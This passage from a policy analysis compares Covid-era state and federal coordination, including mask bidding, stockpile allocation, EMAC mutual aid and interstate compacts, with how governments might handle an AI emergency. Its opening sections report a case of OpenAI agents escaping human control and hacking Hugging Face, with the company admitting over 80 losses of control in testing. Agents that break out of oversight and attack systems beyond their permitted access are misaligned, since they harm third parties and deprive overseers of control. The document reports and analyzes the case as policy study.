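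California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation, sent subpoenas and sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up the profits from them.

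The nuisance claim has some precedent in a 2017 California appeals court decision, which upheld a ruling that made former lead paint companies pay to clean up old houses because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. But Bonta needs to show a continuing danger, because OpenAI had shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, while the lead paint was still on the walls. His best evidence may be OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that he is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and points to the reports and safeguards it has published since July.

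That figure of 80 came from a law enforcement investigation, not a safety report. An attorney general can compel documents, but a company facing penalties has reason to hand over as little as it can. Cal OES might have gotten fuller answers, because developers know their incident reports are exempt from the public records law. But the event did not count as an incident under SB 53, so Cal OES had no incident to ask about.

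The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and can demand documents from companies. It could therefore ask OpenAI much the same questions as the states, under a similar law. Federal and state investigators would then have good reason to share what they found.

The FBI has not publicly described any findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which covered OpenAI's announcement, reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had meant no harm. CISA and CAISI do not appear to have announced any action. CAISI's testing would probably have missed the research model that did most of the hacking. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes the federal vetting scheme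 as covering models before their public release, and OpenAI never meant to release that model.

### An easier test than the next one may be

State and federal officials did not contradict each other over the attack the way they had during Covid. That is weak evidence that they would cooperate in an emergency, because nobody had to make an urgent decision. By the time officials heard that OpenAI was responsible, Hugging Face had already removed the agents. No state needed to borrow staff, and no hospital depended on the models that OpenAI shut down.

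It also helped that the target was Hugging Face, a technology company whose staff used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the harm could have been far greater at a weaker or more critical target, and that nobody knows what a similar swarm would do to a bank, a hospital or a government agency. A county hospital would probably have noticed the attack later, and might never have identified the attacker without help from the FBI or the developer.

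There is stronger evidence that officials depended on what the two companies chose to tell them, even though both were fairly open. The outside review was also limited. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, access to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although the first signs dated from May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The review therefore left open whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents in May, which is still at issue in Bonta's lawsuit.

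It is also unclear whether telling a government earlier would have protected Hugging Face. On July 6, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI warned the maker of the storage service about a flaw in it. A report to CISA or Cal OES that day would have described a compromised internal system that OpenAI believed it had fixed. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face logins in May, but a report would have led to a warning for Hugging Face only if someone at OpenAI had discovered this and included it.

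## Competition for scarce supplies and expertise

During the Hugging Face attack, no state had to compete with another for help. But in the spring of 2020, every state wanted the same masks, tests and ventilators in the same few weeks, as did hospitals, FEMA and foreign governments. Foreign factories made at least 80% of the surgical masks, gowns and gloves that Americans used, and by early February the Chinese government had taken control of the country's medical supply production.

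### The market in spring 2020

The federal government left much of the buying to others. On March 19, 2020, President Trump said that governors were supposed to be getting the supplies and that Washington was "not a shipping clerk". According to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed its first large contracts for N95 masks on March 21, ordering 598 million from five manufacturers. Deliveries began in May, when less than 2% of the order arrived.

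States paid an average of $3 for an N95 mask in spring 2020, up from about 50 cents before the pandemic, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). Louisiana paid $11.49 each for 5,000 of them. The dealer told reporters that he had bought up his competitors' stock, often at high prices, and added a couple of dollars per mask (IMPO's *States Spent Over $7B in Early Scramble for PPE*). Part of Louisiana's money therefore went to dealers reselling masks to one another, which did not increase the supply. The Associated Press found that states spent at least $7 billion on medical gear in those early months and attributed much of that spending to competition between states and huge markups.

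Hospitals were bidding as well. Federal inspectors surveyed them in the last week of March for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Michigan Public (2020) reported that one hospital said the price of its masks had risen from 50 cents to $6, and that another had received federal masks that had expired ten years earlier. Governor Cuomo said the market was like bidding on eBay against every other state, and then against FEMA too.

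Testing supplies also ran short. On March 14, Rick Bright, a senior HHS scientist, warned the White House about a shortage of swabs, most of which came from a manufacturer in locked-down northern Italy. Four days later, Admiral Brett Giroir, who was in charge of federal testing, texted the health secretary that there was no shortage and that states only needed to be directed to the commercial market. Washington State received testing supplies from the federal government, but some were unusable, and its staff had to set up an operation to sort and repackage the rest.

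### What joint buying would have saved

A worldwide shortage would have raised prices even if the United States had bought everything through one office. A hypothetical example shows how much competition among the states alone can add. Suppose a seller has 10 million masks that cost 50 cents each to make. Ohio, Michigan and Indiana each need 5 million. Ohio will pay up to $6 a mask, Michigan up to $5 and Indiana up to $4. If they bid separately, the price rises until Indiana drops out, just above $4. Ohio and Michigan together pay about $40 million, and Indiana gets nothing.

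If the three states buy together and nobody else is bidding, they might pay $1 a mask, or $10 million in total. They get the same 10 million masks and can divide them by need.

| How the states buy | Price per mask | Masks | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | $4 | 10 million | $40 million |
| Together, no other bidder | $1 | 10 million | $10 million |
| Together, against a foreign buyer offering $3 for the whole stock | $3 | 10 million | $30 million |
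| Together, paying extra for new production | $1, and $3.50 for new masks | 12 million | $17 million |

The saving shrinks if an important buyer stays outside the group, as the foreign buyer does here and as FEMA or a hospital chain could. A low price also gives factories no reason to make more. If a factory could produce another 2 million masks on night shifts at a cost of $3 each, it would do so for a price of $4 but not $1. The group can solve this by paying the higher price only for the extra masks. It would then get 12 million masks for less than half of what Ohio and Michigan paid for 10 million.

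### Seizures and diversions

Several buyers said the federal government took supplies they had already ordered. Snopes' *Is Trump Admin Seizing COVID-19 Protective Equipment from States?* collects examples from news reports. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance company, told its staff that federal officials had seized 20 million masks before it could complete the purchase. A Kentucky hospital executive lost four shipments. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado thought he had secured 500 ventilators before FEMA "swept up" all of them.

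The facts in these cases are often unclear. George Gianforcaro, a medical supplier in Delaware, said that FEMA had taken 400,000 N95 masks from two of his shipments in April, according to the New York Daily News' *Medical supplier* (2020). FEMA denied it. Mix 95.7, a Michigan radio station, reported that Gianforcaro had paperwork stating that his masks were subject to the Defense Production Act and that he could be required to hold them for sale to FEMA.

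The Defense Production Act may explain some of the lost orders, because a supplier has to fill a federal contract with a priority rating before its other orders. A governor whose confirmed order disappeared could not easily tell whether the supplier had lawfully put a federal order first, the federal government had seized the goods, or a dealer had found a better price and blamed Washington.

Some states began to hide their purchases. After losing 3 million masks at the Port of New York and New Jersey, Massachusetts used the New England Patriots' team plane to bring more from China. Maryland bought 500,000 tests from South Korea, and Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican, had the National Guard protect them at an undisclosed location. The first batch was faulty, and Maryland had to pay for replacements.

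### How Washington divided the stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal reserve of medicines and medical equipment. Between March 12 and April 19, 2020, HHS sent the states 90% of the stockpile's protective equipment and kept the rest for federal medical teams. It divided most of the states' share by population, using the 2010 census, so the amount each state received had little to do with the severity of its outbreak.

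In March, New Jersey got less than 5% of the N95 respirators it requested, and California got 17.5%. Wyoming got more than ten times its request, and North Dakota, which had requested none, got over 73,000. Louisiana received about 382,000 more surgical masks than it requested, while New Jersey was about 375,000 short. In the last shipment, Vermont and Texas each received 120,900 respirators, according to congressional findings reported by ContagionLive, although Texas has more than forty times as many people.

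Allocating supplies by population was quick and helped officials avoid accusations of favoritism. States had trained for it and knew it from the 2009 flu pandemic, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). Need was also hard to judge in early March, when there were too few tests to show where the virus was. But a March 11 HHS slide had proposed a better plan, which was to send out a quarter of the supplies by population and a quarter to the worst-hit areas, and hold half in reserve. HHS could not tell the Senate committee why it dropped that plan. It decided to allocate by need on April 19, the same day it shipped the last of the states' protective equipment.

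By then FEMA was running the response. Federal plans had given that job to HHS until the White House changed them on March 19. In GAO's later survey of 62 state, local and territorial health departments, 15 said they had not known whom to ask for stockpile supplies during Covid. One department asked for an item and then learned it had requested the country's entire stock.

FEMA could not tell from its records who needed which supplies. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from FEMA’s Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021) found 384 duplicates among 4,280 requests in FEMA's system. FEMA staff cleaned the data by hand and counted 2,772 requests for part of the same period, but did not document how. One state requested 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded the delivery of 1.4 million, but its officials could not tell the auditors whether the rest had arrived.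 FEMA required states to fill in a questionnaire about their hospital beds and existing machines for ventilators, but it had no documented method for masks and gowns.

States that felt shortchanged appealed to officials above FEMA. The agency's own review, FEMA (2021), acknowledges that some went directly to the White House and adds that this happens in all disasters. *Data management issues hurt FEMA’s PPE distribution in early pandemic*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites an NBC News report that White House officials had often bypassed FEMA to send supplies to favored states and companies.

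### Project Airbridge and the Defense Production Act

The federal government also tried to speed up deliveries through Project Airbridge, which paid to fly protective equipment from overseas factories from March 29 to June 30, 2020. A flight took two or three days, compared with 25 to 40 days by sea. Private distributors still owned and sold the goods, but they agreed to send at least half to counties that FEMA chose and could sell the rest to their usual customers. The flights delivered more than 1.7 billion items to the chosen counties. That helped hospitals in the worst weeks, but shortages continued.

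For nearly a month, President Trump resisted calls to use the Defense Production Act, Fortune (2020) reported that April. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) found that by the end of September HHS and FEMA had put priority ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, mostly ventilators and respirators, initially worth about $3.3 billion. By comparison, a handful of agencies issued more than 2.5 million ratings between 2018 and 2024, many of them for military equipment, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025). The two counts are not fully comparable, since one medical contract could cover tens of millions of masks.

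The ventilator contracts worked fairly well. Ford and General Motors had idle factories and teamed up with ventilator makers to build nearly 80,000. Demand then fell, and HHS cut two of its nine contracts. Respirators were harder to supply, because a priority rating moves one customer's order ahead of others without increasing production. In early September, FEMA still had open requests from states and localities for 2.7 million medical N95s and 149 million nitrile gloves. A spokesman for Washington's governor told Good Morning America that the federal government had largely stopped filling requests for protective equipment once the stockpile was empty.

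Building new production lines took longer still. The law also lets the government pay for them, and by September the Pentagon had funded 18 such projects, 12 of them due to finish in 2021. The government had an earlier chance to increase production in March, when Mike Bowen, who ran the mask manufacturer Prestige Ameritech, offered to restart idle lines. He warned that urgent government orders on his running lines would only take masks away from hospitals. Officials did not accept his offer, and in May they proposed a one-year contract, which he turned down as too short to build a business on.

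### Vaccines: one buyer, fifty distributors

The federal government avoided a bidding war among states for vaccines by buying the doses itself, starting with 100 million from Pfizer for $1.95 billion in July 2020. It gave them to the states for free, with shares based on adult population. As in the joint purchase above, there was one price and an agreed division, so no governor had to outbid another.

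Problems arose when state and federal governments had to work together. In December more than a dozen states learned at short notice that their next Pfizer shipments would be smaller than promised. General Gustave Perna, who ran vaccine logistics, apologized for the confusion. In January the health secretary announced that the federal government would release doses it had been holding back. Governors planned bigger clinics, then learned days later that there was no reserve.

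Central purchasing solved the problem of price, but states also lacked the money and staff to give the shots, including nurses in county health departments. The federal government had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a shot by then. Congress did not approve substantial funding for distribution until the last week of the year, after the first doses had shipped. States set their own rules on who could go first, and in parts of Florida elderly people waited in line overnight.

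### What would run short in an AI emergency

In the pathogen case, states could again compete for masks, tests and ventilators, as they did in 2020. The utility attack would mostly cause different shortages, starting with incident responders, the specialists who find attackers in a network, remove them and restore the systems. Many work for private firms that serve customers with standing contracts first. Water and power companies in six states would call the same few firms over one weekend, and few responders know the control systems that run pumps and circuit breakers. A large power company could outbid a small town, much as California could outspend Wyoming on masks. CISA does not charge for its help, but it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025.

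AI can do some of this work, as it did for Hugging Face, so access to the strongest defensive models is valuable. A state cannalways buy that access. The developer decides who gets a new model, and in June the government also vetted the first organizations to use GPT-5.6. A state security team that was not on the list could be left with an older or open model while the gang used a better one to look for flaws.

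Early knowledge of software flaws is scarce because people keep it secret. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Anyone who has not yet installed the fix is then in more danger than before. Organizations that hear about a flaw in advance can plan when to install the fix, while everyone else has to start on the day of publication and try to finish before attackers exploit the flaw.

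The last shortage is computing power. Searching millions of lines of code with a strong model uses a lot of chips, and in an emergency defenders would compete for them with each other and with ordinary customers. A state agency on a standard subscription might hit its usage limit while a bank with reserved capacity kept working. Federal agencies could probably use priority ratings here too, which would move a state's work down the queue, as happened with its mask orders.

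### Who would be served first

In July 2026 the federal government set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws that advanced models find and coordinate their responses. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the White House said the group includes developers of both closed and open models. Officials were worried about the software behind banks, hospitals and energy networks. The story does not mention state governments. A public hospital or a city-owned power company might qualify as a provider, but it is unclear whether a state unemployment office or a county 911 center would.

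Starting with banks and power companies is reasonable, because a failure there would quickly hurt many people and a small group is less likely to leak. States can also get warnings from the Center for Internet Security, but it has relied on membership fees since its federal funding for this work ended in September 2025. Small towns have the fewest security staff and are the least able to pay those fees.

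State and local governments were not under attack during the outages of November 2026, but they could not repair Microsoft's email service themselves and had to wait for the company to do it. Quinlan reports that criminals meanwhile set up websites with misspelled addresses to spread malware, and that rumors of a planned global blackout circulated online. The center had to brief state and local security leaders on both the outages and the rumors. In a real attack, the same few people would be handling all of that while looking for the intruders.

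States might also struggle to use help if they got it. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey, published in November, of AI officials in 33 states and territories. Three-quarters named a lack of staff among their biggest challenges, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44% could set AI policy for the whole state government on their own, and just over half could enforce it. These officials do not usually defend networks, so the survey is only indirect evidence about an emergency. But if a developer offered a state 200 accounts on its best model, someone would have to decide which agencies got them and make sure they were used, and a large bank already has people with the authority to do that.

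### Software fixes can be copied

Software fixes are not scarce in the way masks were. A respirator that went to Wyoming could not also go to New Jersey, but once a vendor has written a fix for a flaw in a pump controller, every water company can have it at almost no cost. States therefore have no reason to bid against each other for it, and officials don't need a formula for dividing it up.

Officials can also relieve some of the other shortages by changing a rule. A federal official could add one security team from each state to the list for early warnings or restricted models in an afternoon, whereas no order signed in March 2020 could have produced a million respirators within days. Every addition raises the risk of a leak, and a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. Those are good reasons to vet the teams, but fifty of them would be a modest addition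 to a group that already includes banks, hospitals and energy companies.

A fix can be copied easily, but someone has to install it at each site. That means testing it on equipment that may be running a town's water supply, and perhaps switching to manual control during installation. Manufacturers no longer issue fixes for some old controllers, so operators have to replace them, and the supply of replacements is limited. Many small water companies have no security staff, and a technician can work in only one town at a time.

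## Interstate compacts and mutual aid

A state that runs out of technicians can borrow them from another state, usually through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), which all fifty states, the District of Columbia and four US territories have passed into law. Southern governors started it after Hurricane Andrew overwhelmed Florida in 1992. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), which represents state emergency directors, runs the compact.

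### How a state borrows help

EMAC's website lays out the procedure. Suppose a flood damages water plants across Kentucky. The governor has to declare an emergency before the state can receive help. Kentucky's emergency agency then opens an event in an online system and requests, say, twenty water engineers for two weeks. Other states check what they can spare and make offers. If Kentucky accepts Ohio's offer, then before the engineers leave, the two states sign a Resource Support Agreement listing the people, the job and the estimated cost. Afterwards the engineers' employers bill Ohio's agency, which checks the bills and sends Kentucky one combined claim.

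The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in *Public Law 104-321* (1996), sets standard legal terms so that states don't have to negotiate them during an emergency. If Ohio sends engineers to Kentucky during a flood, they keep their own supervisors, but Kentucky decides what they work on. Kentucky treats their Ohio licenses as valid, subject to any limits its governor sets. If they make a mistake, they count as Kentucky's agents, and neither they nor Ohio is liable for anything they did in good faith. Ohio compensates them if they are injured, and Kentucky repays Ohio's other costs unless Ohio chooses to donate them.

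Ohio can also refuse to send aid, because Article IV lets a state withhold the resources it needs for its own reasonable protection. The compact does not designate anyone to judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

The largest deployment followed the 2005 hurricanes, when states sent 67,000 people to the Gulf Coast and Florida. According to EMAC's official history, most of them had never heard of the compact, and states waited more than a year to be repaid. By 2015 repayment took weeks once the paperwork was complete. Money is still a problem for small communities that send crews. NEMA's *Key Insights* (2026) reports that only 24 states keep a fund to pay responders quickly.

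### The Covid record

EMAC did far less in the pandemic than it does after a large hurricane. NEMA did not publish a separate count of Covid missions, but NEMA (2024) counted more than 3,600 people deployed in 2020 for all kinds of emergencies. The official history lists about 1,900 for that year's western wildfires, Hurricane Laura and the earthquakes in Puerto Rico, which leaves roughly 1,700 for Covid, civil unrest and everything else. NEMA's *EMAC Committee* (2025) reports that 44 states sent 6,284 people on 290 missions for Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The country had plenty of responders in 2020, but they were busy in their own states, where nearly 49,000 National Guard members were on Covid duty in early May.

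States lent each other equipment in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. California lent ventilators to Illinois and a few other hard-hit states in early April, and two more states shared protective equipment and a public health management team. Then lending slowed. NEMA's executive director, Trina Sheets, said in CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020) that states quickly learned medical resources "needed to be kept close to home". In *Reliable Responders*, she blames shortages of medical staff and protective equipment, along with quarantine rules. A later FEMA checklist for states short of health workers still included requesting them through EMAC, at a time when most other states were short too.

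Quarantine also exposed a gap in the compact's terms. *Weaponizing mutual aid* (Greer, 2021) gives the example of a team that works five days in another state and must then isolate for 14 days at home. The compact does not settle whether the borrowing state owes pay for all 19 days. Greer also argues that a lender cannot recall a team until the borrower releases it, which would make a nervous governor slower to send one. The compact's text has no rule on recall, so a careful state would write one into the agreement before its team left.

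Greer's larger worry is that states that lend help could attach political conditions. A rich state might send nurses only to states that required masks, and a state that had been refused help might retaliate later. Greer offers no case of this during Covid, and records from 2020 suggest that aid was limited simply because states had little to spare.

Remote help avoided part of the problem. NEMA and two partner organizations drafted an executive order, which several governors issued, that used EMAC to let health workers licensed in one state treat patients in another by video. A doctor who helped this way did not have to quarantine afterwards and could return to local patients the same day.

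### Why sharing fails when everyone is hit

Mutual aid works like insurance. Each state can keep a smaller reserve because its neighbors are unlikely to need theirs at the same time. Suppose a state needs an average of 100 responders a month, with a standard deviation of 40. To cover a month two standard deviations above average, it has to keep 180.

If *n* states share their responders freely, each one has to plan for the average need across the group instead of its own. The spread of that average is:

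σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

σ is the standard deviation of one state's needs, and ρ is the correlation between any two states' needs, which ranges from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they rise and fall together. The formula comes from adding the variances of the *n* states (σ² each) and the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs (ρσ² each), dividing by *n*², and taking the square root.

| Correlation (ρ) | Spread left with 10 states | Spread left with 50 states | Responders each of the 50 must keep |
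|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 14% | 111 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 46% | 137 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% | 157 |
| 0.8 | 91% | 90% | 172 |

When states' needs are unrelated, the fifty states together can manage with about 3,400 fewer responders than if each prepared alone. When the correlation between their needs is 0.8, they can manage with only about 400 fewer. Adding members barely helps at that correlation, since going from 10 states to 50 reduces the spread in average need per state only from 91% to 90% of a single state's spread.

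The formula is a simplification because states are not all equally correlated, and the correlation depends on the length of time considered. Every state had a bad outbreak in 2020, but New York's worst weeks were in April and Texas's and Florida's were in July. California could therefore lend ventilators in April and expect them back. The staggered timing would not have helped much with masks, because hospitals use them up.

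In the utility attack, whether states were hit at the same time would depend mainly on shared software. Neighboring states may be good partners if their water companies use different control systems, while Maine and Arizona could be poor ones if their utilities bought the same pump controller. Few states could say which other states use the same software vendors.

### Regional pacts and joint buying

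In 2020, many governors sought to coordinate with neighboring states. Groups of governors on the West Coast and in the Northeast announced joint reopening plans on April 13, and seven Midwestern governors from both parties made a similar promise three days later. None of these pacts was binding.

The Western pact, which Nevada and Colorado soon joined, published shared principles and let each governor decide when to reopen. Its most concrete result came that fall, when scientists from four of the states began reviewing federal vaccine decisions. They endorsed the Pfizer vaccine within days of its federal authorization. In the Midwest, Indiana began reopening most of the state on May 4, while Illinois kept its stay-at-home order until the end of May.

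The Northeastern pact did the most. In early May its seven governors agreed to buy protective equipment and tests together, which would have reduced bidding among them. Shortages then began to ease, and the group turned to reopening before it had set up a joint purchasing program. Officials met weekly and swapped lists of contracts and trusted suppliers. The states coordinated reopening to avoid sending crowds across a border when one state opened its beaches or restaurants before the next. New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Delaware opened state beaches together for Memorial Day weekend.

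Joint buying got further in August, when Maryland, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Ohio and Virginia formed a compact to purchase rapid antigen tests, which give a result in minutes without a laboratory. Each state planned to order 500,000, and they hoped the combined 3 million would persuade manufacturers to expand production. Before the end of the month, the federal government ordered 150 million tests from another manufacturer for distribution across the country, fifty times the compact's planned total. Maryland announced in September that it was buying 250,000 through the compact. Buying jointly was sensible, but the six states began five months into the emergency, and the federal government soon overtook them.

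### When Congress has to agree

The Constitution bars a state from entering "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The Supreme Court has not applied the clause literally. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a border dispute, it reasoned that the clause targets agreements that increase the states' political power and could interfere with federal supremacy. The justices thought it would be absurd if states facing cholera or plague could not act together until Congress had met.

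*U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) gives a practical test for whether an agreement between states needs approval from Congress. Several states had set up a commission, without that approval, to audit companies that did business across their borders. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission had no powers that the states lacked on their own, and each state could reject its rules or leave at any time. The governors' pacts of 2020 easily met that standard. The case law suggests that a simple promise to lend people probably does not need special authority from Congress, although Greer writes that interstate mutual aid does.

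Congressional consent is still useful. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a compact becomes federal law once Congress approves it, if Congress could have legislated on the subject itself. The compact then overrides conflicting state laws, and no state can change its version on its own. Congress can also attach conditions to its consent. When it approved the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) in 1996, it specified that the clause on exchanging information did not require the federal government to share any.

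### Cyber teams under EMAC

EMAC's list of emergencies includes technological hazards, man-made disasters and enemy attacks, so its wording easily covers the utility attack, but using it in practice is harder. According to NEMA's summary of its March 2024 meeting (NEMA, 2024), states had spent very little time working out how to use EMAC in a cyber incident. Angee Morgan, a Kansas emergency official, reminded her colleagues that a state cannot receive help without a governor's declaration, which may never come after a cyberattack. Because a declaration is public, a governor may not want to issue one that could alarm customers or tell the attackers what investigators have noticed. In the first hours, the governor may also have only a few strange log entries to go on.

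Almost all governors can declare an emergency before an event happens, according to NEMA's *Biennial Report 2022* (2022). In the utility attack, the governor of a seventh state could use that power to bring in a team while the water was still running. But in 2021 and 2022, legislators in more than thirty states and territories reacted to Covid orders by introducing bills to limit governors' emergency powers. Some of those bills would shorten declarations or narrow the definition of an emergency, and a narrower definition would also make it harder to borrow help.

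The National Guard has most of the cyber responders that states can lend. In 2024 it had 66 cyber units in 42 states, with about 2,800 people. Some 540 Air National Guard members were ready to respond to state incidents. Guard units have already done such work inside their own states, as in July 2025, when Minnesota's governor called up cyber specialists after an attack on the city of St. Paul. But 2,800 people are few for a country with about 50,000 community water systems. Most serve part-time, and those with civilian cybersecurity jobs may already be fighting the same attack for a bank or a power company. The president can also call them into federal service, which is most likely if a foreign government is behind the attack.

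States can speed up lending with EMAC's Mission Ready Packages, which describe a team, its equipment and its cost in advance so that a borrowing state can choose among them. New York has a cyber response team available through EMAC, but officials at the 2024 meeting said the system needed many more cyber packages. Planning for the pathogen case started earlier. NEMA (2022) describes a CDC-funded project to write packages for anthrax and other biological hazards.

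EMAC was not designed for the private firms that employ many incident responders. Its liability protection covers officers and employees of a state. A state can bring in private specialists by making them its agents through a law or a signed memorandum, but only 27 states have the authority to deploy private or nongovernmental resources. EMAC's license rules help nurses but do little for security specialists, who generally don't need a state license. Security specialists are delayed by background checks, contracts and the need to get login credentials for the affected system, such as a water utility's.

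Much of this work can be done remotely. An analyst in Denver could study a Georgia utility's log files in the morning and return to Colorado's own systems in the afternoon, which makes lending staff less risky for Colorado. But EMAC protects people who render aid "in another state", and it is unclear whether that includes somebody who never leaves Denver. The telehealth orders dealt with a similar uncertainty for doctors, and governors could issue such orders for security staff.

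### Less federal money for shared defense

States also help each other by passing on warnings. For more than twenty years they did this largely through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs and the federal government helped pay for. When a local government reported a new attack, the center would warn the other members.

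The center moved to membership fees after the Department of Homeland Security announced a $10 million funding cut in March 2025. The center covered the gap itself until the end of September. CISA said it would support states in other ways, including grants and free tools, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025).

Membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) fell about 70%, from 18,574 on the day its federal funding ended to 5,618 later, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Fifteen states pay for all their local governments to be members, up from the eleven reported in StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model After Federal Funding* (2026). Those local governments make up just over half of the remaining members. Connecticut found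 the money but was unsure it could continue, and Washington State left because of a budget deficit.

The operator argues in Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that it has kept up the quality of its warnings because automation and fewer requests from federal agencies made up for the loss of staff. That may be true of the warnings it writes, but a town that has left no longer receives the members' warnings or reports unusual activity to the center. A gang testing its methods before a larger attack would probably start with small, poorly defended utilities, so losing those reports could delay the first warning for everyone.

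Federal cyber grants have been unreliable too. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program offered $1 billion over four years, according to the National Association of Counties' *Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, the same day as the center's funding, and Congress briefly revived it in the deal that reopened the government that fall. In November the House voted to renew it through 2033 in a bill that would extend the grants to AI systems, according to Route Fifty's *New bill would reauthorize state and local cyber grant program* (2025). Senators introduced a simpler renewal bill in December, but the temporary extension ran only to January 30, 2026. A county can buy software with money that may stop in two months, but hiring an analyst with it would be unwise. The 2025 grant rules also barred states from spending the money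 on MS-ISAC membership.

### What a compact on AI incidents would need

States could add to EMAC without amending it. Its administrators warn members not to alter the text, and a formal amendment would have to pass dozens of legislatures. But Article VII allows any group of states to make supplementary agreements, so a few could start with terms for AI incidents and others could join later.

The most useful change would be to let states ask for help before they publicly declare an emergency. A northern compact of six states and three Canadian provinces already handles requests without a declaration, for problems such as ambulance shortages and chemical spills. States could let their security chiefs make confidential requests for remote help, and require a declaration only when a team has to travel or the cost exceeds an agreed amount.

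Members would also have to commit to sharing incident reports, which California's law allows but does not require. The receiving state would need a legal duty to keep the reports confidential. An agreement between emergency agencies can't override a public records law, so legislatures would have to enact that duty, or Congress could approve the compact and make it federal law.

The private specialists also need terms set in advance. The compact could make them agents of the requesting state, cover work done from home, and fix an hourly rate. It could also include shared background checks, so that an analyst cleared in Ohio does not need another check in Indiana.

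When many states ask for help at once under EMAC, each borrower makes its own deal with each lender, and nobody ranks the requests. A review of the Covid response by Brown University's Watson Institute recommended that emergency plans set out how to allocate scarce resources when the whole country is affected. Suppose twenty states ask for 60 cyber teams in total and only 25 are free. The members could agree beforehand to send teams first to places where a failure could kill people within a day, starting with those that have no security staff, and to keep five teams back for states not yet hit. A governor might still refuse to send a team, but would have to explain why to the other members instead of quietly not making an offer.

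A compact limited to warnings and loans of staff would probably not need consent from Congress. It probably would need consent if it gave a joint commission the power to order a model shut down across all the member states, because that would look much more like the political power that worried the Court in 1893. Consent would also help in that case, since Congress can authorize state action that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too heavily.

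No state appears to have proposed a compact on AI incidents. The states have instead been copying one another's statutes, which Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". His *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a common national baseline. None of the three laws requires a state to send an analyst or a warning to another. Congress might also restrict what a compact could cover. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI while letting states regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under such a law, states could almost certainly still lend each other staff, but they might not be able to jointly require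 developers to report what happens during training.

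## How far the Covid record predicts an AI incident

Covid is the only recent emergency in which every state needed help at the same time, so it is the natural precedent for an AI emergency. But a virus spreads from person to person and fills local hospitals, whereas a few companies run the most capable AI models and sell them in every state at once. The failures of 2020 that came from how state and federal governments work together are likely to recur, but those that came from the nature of the virus may not.

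### The Covid Crisis Group's diagnosis

Congress set up a commission to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it never did the same for Covid. The Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts who had been preparing for such a commission, published its own findings in April 2023 as a book, *Lessons from the Covid War*. Philip Zelikow, a historian who had directed the September 11 commission's staff, led the group. The group held 195 listening sessions with 274 people, according to American Scientist's *The COVID Commission That Never Was* (2024).

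The group blamed poor organization more than a lack of knowledge or money. Zelikow (2023) wrote in *How America Lost the COVID-19 War* that the country had met a 21st-century emergency with structures designed for 19th-century problems. Aragon (2023), a California health official, gives the example of public health in a review titled *Lessons from the Covid Wars*, noting that federal agencies have limited influence over thousands of state and local departments. The group found that American government was better at running programs and doing research than at carrying out operations quickly. The main exception it identified was Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program that the Defense Department largely ran.

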